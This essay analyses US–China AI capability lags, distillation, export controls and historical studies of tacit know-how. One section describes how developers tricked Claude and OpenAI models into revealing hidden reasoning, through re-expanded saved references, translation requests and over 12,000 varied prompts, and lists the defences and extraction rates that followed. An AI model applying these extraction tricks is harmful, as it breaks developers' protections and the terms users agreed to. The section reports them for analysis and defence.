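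Measured lags over the same years show no clear effect from the chip controls. The longest Chinese lag in Epoch AI's series began with GPT-4, five months after the first controls, and later lags were shorter. This doesn't prove that skill made up for missing chips, because DeepSeek's parent company had bought its 10,000 chips before the controls, and other developers rented chips abroad or got them despite the rules. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the compute gap between the US and China hardly changed, and that this is why the capability gap hardly changed either. If so, the controls may have stopped Chinese developers from narrowing the compute gap, but they didn't produce the change in supply needed for a natural experiment.

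### Earlier limits on outputs

OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, from users. This partially cut off rivals from the start, since they could train on the final answers but not on the steps that led to them. DeepSeek's R1 still matched several of o1-preview's scores within 4.3 months. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its models into revealing their reasoning, so some of it may have leaked. But ByteDance later got similar gains by applying reinforcement learning to an open model, which suggests that hidden reasoning wasn't the main obstacle for a capable team. Google at first showed users the reasoning of its Gemini models but soon began hiding it, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects.

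Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. It has seen no attempts to distil that model or Mythos 5, which is also closed to the public. Rivals trying to match Mythos Preview therefore had to do so without its outputs, at least until 9 June, when Anthropic released the closely related Fable 5 to everyone.

Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Mythos Preview and scored about 5.5 points lower on the ECI. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 to learn from it. If so, Moonshot got fairly close to Mythos Preview in 100 days without training on Fable 5's outputs, though it may well have used those of older versions of Claude. In mid-October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. That puts the best open model level with the frontier of mid-March to mid-April,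 so six months after Mythos Preview came out, it had at most just caught up with it.

At the average Chinese lag of seven months, Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview in early November, but scaling01's trend lines pointed to late December for Moonshot and March 2027 for Chinese developers as a group. If the March forecast is right, the 11-month lag will look like an effect of losing access. But Mythos Preview may have been an unusually large advance, which would have taken anyone longer to match. The forecast also used trends from years when distillation was possible, so it predicted a long lag without assuming any loss of access.

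American rivals are a better comparison. OpenAI and Google have plenty of chips and little need to distil Claude, so the time they took to match Mythos Preview would show how hard the advance was. If they needed five months and Chinese developers needed 11, the restriction could explain at most part of the six-month difference, alongside chips and skill. Repeating the calculation for an older, freely available Anthropic model would show how large the difference normally is.

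### The defences of autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI developers were using several methods to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's answers include a coded reference that Anthropic's system can use to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full text. Another developer asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. Yet another tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

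OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports similar activity on OpenAI's models, with the first signs in early July. It explains that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing their reasoning and did not break OpenAI's encryption.

Anthropic announced new defences in October, and OpenAI described its own on 20 November. OpenAI's system now drops a model's saved reasoning if a user edits an earlier message, and it checks whether the instructions a model sends to outside software contain reasoning (O’Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026). In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (dates from 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*, 2026). The company also bans thousands of accounts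 a week, and in some weeks tens of thousands (新智元, *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战*, 2026).

An attacker can still get model outputs when only 0.2% of its attempts succeed. If it tries 12,000 different tricks, that rate gives it 24 that work, and it needs only one that it can repeat until the company notices. Account bans can also fail to cut off access. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

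OpenAI also ran a small experiment that isolates the value of hidden reasoning better than any of these events. It trained copies of the same student model on data from a model of Astra's class, either with the exact reasoning or with only the summaries and final answers that ordinary users see. 新智元 reports that students trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, and O’Shei adds that they stayed ahead after a little reinforcement learning. The student, the teacher and the engineers were the same, so the difference must come from the data. The experiment shows how much followers would likely lose if the defences work, but only if their engineers are as experienced as OpenAI's. A less practised team might lose more, because it couldn't rebuild the missing reasoning by training, or less, because it had never made good use of such reasoning.

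Zhipu AI may be the first company to show the effect. It reportedly delayed its next model, GLM-5.5, partly because of such defences. This is plausible, since Anthropic had earlier described how Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days to record the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. If distillation had been making up for something Zhipu lacked, one would expect losing access to cause a delay. But other causes may also have contributed, and a company with a late model has an obvious reason to blame an outside obstacle rather than its own engineers.

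### The November rule on overseas computing

On 19 November, the day before OpenAI described its defences, a US rule on renting chips abroad took effect. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about twice as many as Hugging Face used to train SmolLM3, but a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster.

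According to Morrison Foerster, the rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Operators have to add together sites that they run as a single system, so they can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings. The rule also extends licence requirements for the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

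AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled, and that it expects Chinese developers to train more at home and use overseas chips mainly to serve customers. Moonshot reportedly expects to go 12 months or more between models, up from six.

Moonshot's longer interval between releases would increase its average lag even if each new model were as close to the leader on release day as before. The lag grows until the next release, so its average exceeds the release-day lag by half the interval. Doubling the interval from six months to 12 would therefore add three months. That increase would not come from a change in the engineers' skill, but an analyst comparing averages from before and after the rule could easily count it as a loss of capability.

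Existing services can run until February, and a training run can take three months, so the rule will hardly affect models released before spring 2027. Companies may also hurry to finish large runs before the deadline, which would make their lag shrink for a while and then grow sharply.

### Whether fewer chips also slow the growth of skill

If engineers learn mainly from running experiments, a follower that loses chips should lose some skill as well. The closest evidence is about how much compute inventions take. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and recorded how powerful the researchers' hardware was. The first Transformer, for example, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single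 machine with eight chips.

Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 algorithmic improvements with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or with no more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow how fast rival countries improve their algorithms. Doubling a tight limit would make little difference, because the improvements' requirements are spread over many powers of ten.

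The conclusion is weaker for the future. Among improvements that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the power of the hardware rose 2.1-fold a year. If those trends continue, the typical improvement will need around 1,000 H100 chips by 2028. That is slightly more than a Chinese company can now rent from one overseas data centre without the operator needing a licence.

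Practical skill probably depends on chips more than invention does. Nine of the 36 improvements required almost no training compute, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and researchers only had to check that they worked. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Testing ZeRO, which divides a model's memory between chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Engineers can read about ZeRO without owning any chips, but they need 10,000 chips to learn what goes wrong when it runs on that many.

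Barnett's figures also omit most of the work that builds tacit skill: failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, everything inside closed companies and all of post-training. Barnett therefore calls them a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The study shows that a country short of chips can keep publishing ideas, which its own companies and their rivals can read, but not that its engineers can keep getting better at large training runs.

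Moonshot's forecast gives a rough sense of how much practice could be lost. Its engineers would train six major models in three years at a rate of one every six months, but only three at a rate of one every 12 months. Barnett expects scarcity to push researchers towards more efficient methods, so the team would probably become very good at economising but short of practice at the largest scale. A single estimate of missing skill can't describe both changes.

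### What a longer lag would mean

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and frontier compute grows tenfold a year. By the lag formula, the compute gap alone should put the follower 12 months behind. Now suppose the new defences stop it from distilling, and its lag grows from seven months to 11 while its chips stay the same. Distillation had been worth about four months, and it had been making up for a shortage of chips. The compute gap would account for the whole 11-month lag, with nothing left to attribute to a shortfall in skill, data, talent or secrets, at least if copying published methods helps both companies equally. If the lag instead grew to 15 months, three months would remain for all the other causes together.

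The growth in lag thus measures how much distillation was helping, and the new total is better evidence of the weaknesses that distillation was hiding. A complete cut-off is useful here because it removes the most uncertain term from the calculation. What happens afterwards could narrow the explanation further.

| After the outputs stop | Most likely explanation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
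| The lag doesn't change | Distillation added little | The defences leak, or older distilled data still helps |
| It grows, then shrinks when the company gets more chips | Distillation had replaced compute | New chips also allow more practice |
| It grows, then shrinks when the company buys data | Distillation had replaced data | Skilled staff chose the data well |
| It grows, then shrinks over several training runs with the same chips and data budget | The team is learning skills it had been able to do without | The team is rediscovering rivals' secrets |
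| It grows and stays large | The company lacks something it can't easily buy or learn | The leaders have sped up |

On Artificial Analysis's index, the leaders pulled further ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro just as the cut-offs began, but mainly because of new American models. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that the defences or the chip rule widened the gap.

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened access after followers had taken an unusually large amount of data, so the timing wasn't random. Followers may have been doing better than usual just before the cut-off, and some slowdown could have happened without it.

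### Separating two cut-offs in the same season

A company that lost access to hidden reasoning in October and November and will lose rented chips in February has no period in which only one of them was missing, so if its lag grows by four months during 2027, its history can't show which loss was responsible. Each loss also makes the other worse. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", because a company without spare chips can pay for a rival's model to generate data. Without that option, the company has to generate the data on its own chips, and it will have fewer of them.

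Some companies own most of their chips while others rent them abroad, and some distil much more heavily than others. By comparing companies with all four combinations, a researcher could separate the effect of losing access to chips from the effect of losing access to model outputs. These numbers are invented and show how much each company's lag grows in a year.

| | Owns its chips | Rents its chips abroad |
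|---|---|---|
| Distils little | 1 month | 3 months |
| Distils heavily | 2.5 months | 5 months |

The company that owns its chips and distils little has lost almost nothing, so its lag would have grown by one month anyway. Losing rented chips adds two months, and losing model outputs adds one and a half. If the effects were independent, the company that lost both would fall 4.5 months further behind. It falls five months further behind, so the other half month comes from losing both together.

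Real companies are hard to place in this table. Anthropic's figures average out to about 1.6 million exchanges a day for Alibaba, 860,000 for DeepSeek and 250,000 for Moonshot. DeepSeek would have counted as a light user in February and a heavy one in July. A company that looks like a light user may also have used OpenAI's models or bought transcripts. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can freely distil from that developer's model. The cut-off could therefore slow a company that never used Claude, by making Alibaba's next Qwen model worse, and the comparison would then understate the cut-off's effect.

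There are also too few leading Chinese developers to compare in groups, since the rule of thumb for studies of staff moves would call for dozens in each group. A researcher can get more evidence from each company by comparing its progress across subjects. The distillation campaigns concentrated on coding, software tool use and step-by-step reasoning, so losing access to model outputs should slow progress in those areas first. Having fewer chips should also hurt broad factual knowledge, which comes mostly from pretraining.

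CNAS warns against drawing conclusions from models' strengths and weaknesses at a single date. Chinese models already do relatively well on science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles, which could mean that science and programming are easier to distil or that companies care about them more. A change in this pattern soon after access to model outputs is cut would be better evidence of distillation, because a company's priorities would probably not change at the same time.

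A direct experiment would avoid most of these problems. CNAS describes training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, with and without distilled data, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and full-scale runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A small version with open models is affordable, but measuring skill would require two teams, one experienced and one newly trained. With the same chips and raw data, each team would build one model with distilled data and one without. If the distilled data improved the new team's model much more than the experienced team's, it would have been substituting for skill that the new team didn't yet have.

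## Know-how separated from machines in older industries

Nobody has run that two-team experiment in AI, but economists have looked for similar cases in older industries, where sometimes only the machines or only the instructors arrived. In December 2026 a journal retracted one of the most cited examples, a study of Italian factories, so the case for lasting effects of know-how now depends on other evidence.

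### The retracted study of Italian factories

Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, studied the Productivity Program, a part of American aid to Italy after the Second World War. Between 1952 and 1958, the programme trained Italian managers at American companies and supplied Italian companies with advanced machines. The political scientist Ansell (2026), in *Performing the Social Sciences*, explains that the study's design relied on an unexpected budget cut, which had supposedly confined the programme to five provinces. Companies elsewhere had also applied and missed out only because of their location, so their results would show how similar companies did without the help.

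The paper reported that training improved companies' performance for at least 15 years, while the benefit of new machines levelled off. It also reported that training and machines were each worth more when combined. The study was close to the ideal four-team comparison described earlier, with machines in place of chips.

None of these results is reliable. In a comment published under the same title, the economic historian Cantoni (2026) found that the programme was much smaller than the paper claimed, with probably about 360 managers travelling rather than 1,275. Cantoni found no sign that the programme was limited to certain provinces, and one of the paper's five, Monza, was not yet a province in the 1950s. Cantoni also could not locate the archival records on the companies that took part.

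The *American Economic Review* had been investigating the paper since early 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026). Giorcelli sent the journal images of documents said to be from the 1950s. Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026) reported that a font specialist hired by the journal concluded that nine of the ten images contained text from the digital era. In one image, the letters matched a free computer font released in 2001. The journal's editor lost confidence in the findings and retracted the paper on 1 December. Giorcelli contests the retraction.

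Even if the company records were found, the lack of a provincial limit would make it impossible to tell whether sending managers abroad made companies grow. If any company in Italy could join, those that sent managers chose to do so, and they may have been the ambitious ones that would have grown anyway.

### Soviet machines in Chinese steel plants

A second study, Giorcelli and Li's *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (2026), makes a similar comparison in China. It examines the 156 Projects, large industrial complexes that the Soviet Union helped China build in the 1950s. The Soviet Union provided modern machinery and sent experts to train engineers, production supervisors and technicians. The paper's 2022 version explains that some plants got one without the other because projects ran late, for reasons particular to each, and the alliance between the two countries then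 ended unexpectedly before every plant had received all the planned help.

Giorcelli and Li follow Chinese steel plants for more than four decades. They report that plants that received Soviet machines without training saw their advantage fade. Plants that also received training kept performing better, upgraded their technology while China was closed to the world, and exported more to Western countries once it opened. Nearby plants in related businesses also gained.

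If these results are right, they suggest that equipment loses its value to people who never learned to use and improve it. But they share an author with the retracted paper and also depend on historical records the researchers assembled themselves. Il Post's *C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico* (2026) reported that other economists had begun to question more of Giorcelli's work online, and that Giorcelli had not responded to the accusations. The retraction covers only the Italian paper, which Li did not co-write. Even so, it would be unwise to give the Chinese results any weight until somebody independent has checked the plant records.

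The comparison may also be biased, because weak managers may have caused some of the delays, in which case the plants without training were worse to begin with. Soviet experts would have brought drawings, procedures and trade secrets as well as practical judgement, so the study could not separate the effect of tacit knowledge from that of knowledge that had been withheld.

*The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* offers another possible test. It combines the accounts of every enterprise in Soviet Karelia with records of more than 5,000 North American specialists who went there between the wars. It looks only at wood processing, which avoids comparing very different industries. But many of the specialists brought tools and machinery, so it will be hard to separate their skill from their equipment here too.

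### A randomised trial in Indian textile mills

*Does Management Matter?* (2013) provides better evidence, from an experiment. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues offered free consulting to large textile companies near Mumbai and randomly chose which plants would get the full version. Consultants spent a month at every plant diagnosing problems and recommending changes, then stayed four more months at the chosen plants to help make those changes. In the first year, productivity at the chosen plants rose by 17% relative to the others.

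This result is convincing because the plants that got the extra help were chosen at random, so the owners' ambition could not have determined which ones got it. The consultants also brought no new looms. Because every plant had received the diagnosis, the 17% measures what four months of working alongside an expert added to a set of recommendations. This is similar to comparing AI teams that have only a recipe with teams that also have an adviser.

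The extra help didn't necessarily involve tacit knowledge, though. Many of the changes, such as recording defects and tracking stock, were simple enough for anyone to write down. Owners had often gone without them because they doubted the changes would be profitable. The consultants may have succeeded mainly by persuading people and by being there every day to make sure the work got done.

When some of the same researchers went back nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the new practices but still used many more of them than the other plants did. One of the most common reasons for dropping a practice was that the manager who knew it had left. A company can apparently lose know-how in a few years even if it keeps all its equipment, which matters for AI companies because their staff change jobs often.

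### Scientists dismissed and buildings bombed

Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares how losing scientists and losing buildings affected university departments' research output, measured by publications. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed university scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. Some departments lost many of their staff and others lost nobody. During the war, Allied bombs destroyed some departments' buildings and missed others. Waldinger followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria until 1980.

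A department that lost 10% of its scientists produced 0.2 standard deviations less in the short run, and its output was still lower almost half a century later. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect didn't last.

Waldinger could separate the two losses because they happened to different departments, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their research. The government picked its victims by ancestry and politics. Bombers aimed at cities and could rarely choose which university building they hit.

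A tenth of the staff and a tenth of the buildings aren't comparable amounts, so the results don't show that people matter four times as much as equipment. Mathematicians in particular can work almost anywhere, and the dismissed scientists were better than average. The effects of losing scientists also lasted longer partly because the authorities rebuilt the laboratories after the war, while most of the exiles never returned.

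The larger problem for a study of tacit skill is that departments lost talent and experience together when a physicist was dismissed. Waldinger found that losing eminent scientists did particular damage, and that departments that lost good people later hired weaker ones. That looks more like a loss of reputation and of the ability to attract talent than a loss of technique.

Two of Waldinger's other papers on the dismissals come closer to the question. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found that scientists who kept their posts did not publish less after losing colleagues, even excellent ones. But *Quality Matters* (2010) found that when the quality of a mathematics department's professors fell by one standard deviation, a doctoral student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal fell by 13 percentage points, and the chance of eventually becoming a full professor fell by 10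 points.

Evidently, only beginners needed experts nearby. This fits the idea that research skill passes from master to apprentice, although eminent professors also suggest better problems to their students and help them find jobs, which could also explain the difference. If AI companies are similar, one that loses some of its veterans may do well for a while with those who remain, but it would suffer later, when it has to train newcomers.

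### A laser that nobody built from a paper

Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) describes how British physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser after a Canadian laboratory announced it in 1970. Collins observed know-how passing from one person to another, which none of the economic studies did. The transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser was fairly cheap, used ordinary parts and was described in published articles. The physicists were competent and wanted to build one, but many had trouble. Equipment, talent and motivation were therefore unlikely to explain their difficulty.

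Collins found no team that had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one. Talking to a middleman who knew all about the laser but had never built one didn't help. Contact with a successful builder didn't guarantee success either, and learners usually needed repeated visits or phone calls.

The articles left out that the wire connecting a capacitor to the upper electrode has to be short. A long wire slows the electrical discharge that drives the laser. Early builders whose layout happened to need only a short wire got a working laser without knowing that the length mattered, so they couldn't have reported it. A newcomer who copied the circuit diagram exactly could still place the capacitor too far away. The random seed that spoiled Hugging Face's first SmolLM3 run was a similar problem, since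 the design was right on paper and the fault lay in something nobody had thought to mention.

The knowledge about the wire was tacit for a few years, until somebody understood it and could pass it on in one sentence. Some of the difficulty never came from tacit knowledge. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist told Collins that visitors always got truthful answers but were not told everything. Collins's method could show that personal contact was necessary, but not how much of what people learned that way was skill and how much was secrets.

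### Twenty years of measuring sapphire

Collins's later study of sapphire, the source of the five kinds of tacit knowledge described earlier, concerns a measurement instead of a machine. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that, once struck, keeps vibrating for a very long time. They describe this property by a quality factor, Q:

*Q = π × frequency × time for the vibration to fade to 37% of its starting size*

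A team in Moscow had reported values for sapphire of up to about 400 million. At that value, a crystal vibrating 30,000 times a second would take about 70 minutes to fade that far. Western laboratories kept getting much lower figures, and for about twenty years nobody outside Russia could repeat the result.

Almost anything that touches the crystal absorbs energy and lowers the reading. The Moscow physicists hung it from a very fine thread, and the thread, the clamp that held it and the way they greased it all affected the reading. A member of the team sometimes greased the thread by running it over his skin. Physicists at Glasgow got comparable values only after people from the two laboratories had worked together.

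The visits taught the Glasgow team technique and also convinced it that the Russians were right. A Western physicist who got a low value in the 1980s could reasonably suspect that the Moscow figure was a mistake and stop trying. The Glasgow team had seen how carefully and patiently the Russians worked at the bench, so it trusted their result enough to persist after its own failures. Part of the twenty-year delay therefore came from doubt and lack of effort, and learning the skill takes much less time than that. AI followers seldom have this problem, because anyone can use a leader's released model and see that the result is possible.

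Collins suggested that scientific papers describe how hard an experiment was as well as its method, for instance by reporting how long the researchers took to get it working the first time and how often it worked after that. A reader in Glasgow would then have known that months of failure were normal. An AI company could similarly report how many large runs it abandoned before the successful one, which would give outsiders a rough measure of the practice behind a recipe.

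### What imitation costs, and how fast secrets leak

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), by the economist Edwin Mansfield with Schwartz and Wagner, measured the same problem using figures from companies on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long, even though the imitator could see the finished product and knew that it worked and that people would buy it.

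In about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Mansfield and colleagues attributed this to know-how that the original company had built up through long experience with related products and hadn't disclosed in its patents. These cases come closest to isolating tacit skill. The survey's average imitation costs can't isolate it because they include the imitator's own factory and equipment.

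Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) asked 100 American companies how soon rivals learned what they were doing. Rivals typically knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew how it worked in detail within about a year of its appearance. The information spread through suppliers, customers, conversations at conferences and employees who changed jobs.

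The two surveys suggest that learning what a rival did is often quicker than copying it. If a product took three years to develop, its details would leak in about one year, but an imitator would still need about two years of its own work. Some of that time would go on construction and testing that even the most skilled engineers would have to do. The surveys also rely on executives' memories and estimates, and executives know more about their own costs than about what their rivals had found out.

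Withheld knowledge that leaks within about a year can't easily explain a gap that lasts many years. But most AI lags are shorter than a year, so the same surveys are consistent with secrets explaining them.

### Why these effects don't convert into months of AI lag

Mansfield measured time, but most of these studies measured output. Waldinger's effects are in standard deviations of publications, and the Indian ones are in percentages of productivity. As with effective compute, the number of months an effect is worth depends on how fast the leaders are improving. A 17% gain is worth about eight years if productivity at the best textile mills grows by 2% a year, but only 20 months if it grows by 10%. Neither figure applies to AI, which improves much faster.

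Mansfield's 70% figure doesn't apply to AI either. It measures how long a company takes to match one fixed product, whereas an AI follower is chasing a leader that releases a better model every few months. Drug makers also had to get their products approved, and machinery makers had to build production lines. The older studies can still be useful for AI as study designs and as evidence about which kinds of know-how last.

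### What the AI cases have and lack

The table compares some of the older studies with the AI cases from earlier sections on three of the conditions for isolating tacit skill.

| Case | Was the change unrelated to ability? | Did one input change alone? | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian textile mills | Yes, chosen at random | Yes, help without new machines | 9 years |
| German and Austrian departments | Largely | Yes, people or buildings | Almost 50 years |
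| Sapphire measurements | No | Roughly, since papers came long before visits | About 20 years |
| Meta's hiring in 2025 | No, it followed a failed model | No, data and chips changed too | 18 months |
| Departures from xAI | No, the founders could choose | Roughly, since the chips stayed | Under a year |
| Cut-offs of autumn 2026 | Only in part | No, outputs and chips went together | A few weeks |

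xAI most resembles Waldinger's departments, because it lost many of its founders and kept its equipment. But a founder who expects a company to do badly has a good reason to leave, so the decline may have caused the departures. The Nazi dismissals avoid that problem because the scientists didn't choose to go.

A visa lottery would be closer to chance, if one company's experienced recruit got a permit and another's didn't. Both companies would have made an offer to such a person, and afterwards they would differ only in whether the recruit arrived. A single engineer might not change a company's lag measurably, but researchers could look at the part of training that the engineer was hired to run.

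Long-term follow-up is harder in AI than in steel or physics. Nine years after the Indian experiment, the mills were still weaving cloth on much the same kind of loom. But hardly any of the practical skill that AI engineers had in December 2017, when the Transformer was six months old, would help them with a large training run nine years later, in December 2026. By the time a researcher could see whether know-how lasts, that know-how would be obsolete. Shorter studies would have to check instead whether an experienced team keeps its advantage from one model generation to the next as methods change.

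## What insiders and forecasting models assume about the value of know-how

One way to value an AI company's know-how is to ask its employees, who see it at first hand. In the Redwood Research post on inside information, Buck and Anders informally asked employees and valued the know-how at about two and a half months. People who model the race between the US and China need a similar figure and have mostly had to guess it. All these figures rest on judgement, and hardly any measure tacit skill directly.

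### Two and a half months of foresight

Buck estimates the value of inside information by imagining a choice between a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that shows everything Buck would otherwise learn over the next few months. The further ahead the crystal ball has to see to be as useful as the job, the more the inside information is worth. Buck's median guess is 2.5 months. The median answer among the company staff Buck asked was similar, but Buck doesn't report how many answered and would like somebody to do a proper survey.

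The figure is low partly because Buck already talks often to researchers at the leading companies and hears the rumours. An outsider without those contacts would presumably gain more from the job. An employee also learns only some of one company's secrets. Buck thinks a technical employee probably closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive.

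Buck also values information by how much it helps to make AI go well, which is very different from how much it would help a rival train a better model. By that measure, Buck considers knowledge of how companies train models to behave safely the most useful inside information, while algorithms and architecture have mattered least. No published change in architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, seems important to Buck for understanding whether a model is safe. A rival such as Moonshot would care much more about these changes, because a method that halves the cost of training is very valuable to it even if a safety researcher learns nothing from it.

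Inside information in this sense includes more than tacit skill, such as test results for unreleased models, written secrets and impressions of which managers can be trusted. But it leaves out what employees learn by doing the work and nobody has managed to express. An engineer who has rescued several large training runs but knows no secrets would have almost nothing to offer on Buck's scale, yet might be exactly the person a lagging developer needs.

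Buck and Anders argue that the leading companies can't have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data. This argument uses the same subtraction as the lag formula. They concede in a footnote that distillation probably helped the open models, so their developers' algorithms may be further behind than the models are. How much missing skill could matter therefore depends on how much distillation helped, and Epoch AI's guess about that is too rough to settle the question.

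A few secrets may also have been worth far more than the typical 2.5 months. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between model size and data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI's early work on reasoning was another such secret, but Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it, so a company can misjudge whether its own knowledge is secret.

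### Higher estimates of what secrets are worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who was starting an AI investment firm, valued secrets much more highly in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead by default, and thought that if they could protect their algorithmic secrets, the advantage could easily be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. If frontier compute grows tenfold a year, those factors equal a lead of one to two years. By the same conversion, Buck's 2.5 months equals a factor of only 1.6.

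No lead of that size has appeared. DeepSeek released R1 seven months after the essay, and Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average. But Aschenbrenner's estimate depended on companies keeping their secrets, and much of their know-how got out. Researchers moved between companies, DeepSeek published a working method for training reasoning models, and followers, by Anthropic's account, collected Claude's answers at scale. Chinese engineers also worked out many things for themselves. If they would have done so anyway, better security wouldn't have preserved a lead of years, and the estimate was too high. Nobody has evidence showing whether the lead failed to appear because know-how got out or because the estimate was wrong from the start.

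More recently, Parrack (2026) also treats secrets as easy to use once somebody has them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take up most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying algorithmic secrets. "Overnight" is about right for stolen weights, since a thief with enough chips can run the model without knowing how to train one. It is less plausible for algorithms, because even ByteDance's experienced engineers took about eight weeks to get good results from DeepSeek's published method. If training depends heavily on tacit skill, as Dylan Patel and others who stress talent and experience tend to think, a thief would gain less from stolen algorithms than Parrack fears.

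Parrack thinks the durable American advantage is in chips, where the US leads China by about nine to one. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times faster at equal capability, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute. The estimate doesn't include any difference in skill, so it would understate the American advantage if Chinese engineers were less practised, and overstate it if they had learned to use compute better because chips were scarce.

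### A diffusion share derived from two guesses

Gan's model of a race between two countries does include the spread of knowledge, which Gan calls diffusion. Besides doing its own research, the follower absorbs 10.6% of its remaining gap to the leader each month. At the start of the scenario, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Gan calculated that share from a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, based on estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, put the American lead at about four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. It gave the longer figure for catching up because, it said, much of China's progress comes from distillation and from algorithms that Americans discovered.

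The 81% therefore restates the AI Futures Project's opinion and shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence. It is also sensitive to that opinion. If the forecasters had guessed nine months instead of 12, the diffusion share would be 58% in the simplified version of the model with constant research speeds.

The model has no separate term for tacit skill. Skill would affect both parts of the model, since a more skilled team does better research and makes better use of what it copies. In the simplified version, a follower that became 10% better at both would take 10.9 months instead of 12 to catch up with a leader that had stopped advancing.

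Gan's figures do imply, however, that the follower's research is slower than its shortage of chips would explain. At the same date and level of capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, and Parrack's figures rest on roughly the same relationship. A follower with a ninth of the leader's chips should then manage a third of the leader's pace, about two and a half times what Gan's follower achieves. Less skilled engineers, weaker data or fewer able researchers could account for the shortfall. Alternatively, the one-year catch-up estimate could be too long. If the follower did research at a third of the leader's pace, diffusion would supply only about half its progress, and it would catch up in eight or nine months.

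Gan also tried halving diffusion, and the result depends on the follower's own research. If American companies improve their security, the follower absorbs knowledge at half the previous rate, and nothing replaces what it has lost, it needs 14.9 months to catch up. In the other case, the follower has been doing more of the work itself all along, so it is still six months behind and moving at the same speed, but less of its progress comes from diffusion. It then catches up sooner, as the table shows.

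| Share of progress from diffusion | Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Time to catch up if the leader halts |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months |

All four followers have the same lag, but if the leader halted, one could overtake it after six months while another would need a year. The difference comes from how well each can advance with nobody to copy, which depends partly on practical training skill and can't be measured by lag alone.

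### Homegrown and US-derived capability

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the question that matters for policy is how the gap between the US and China would change if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese models' capabilities by source. Homegrown capability comes from domestic compute, talent and data. US-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, people who return from abroad, and the help that Chinese engineers get from using American models. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to prevent.

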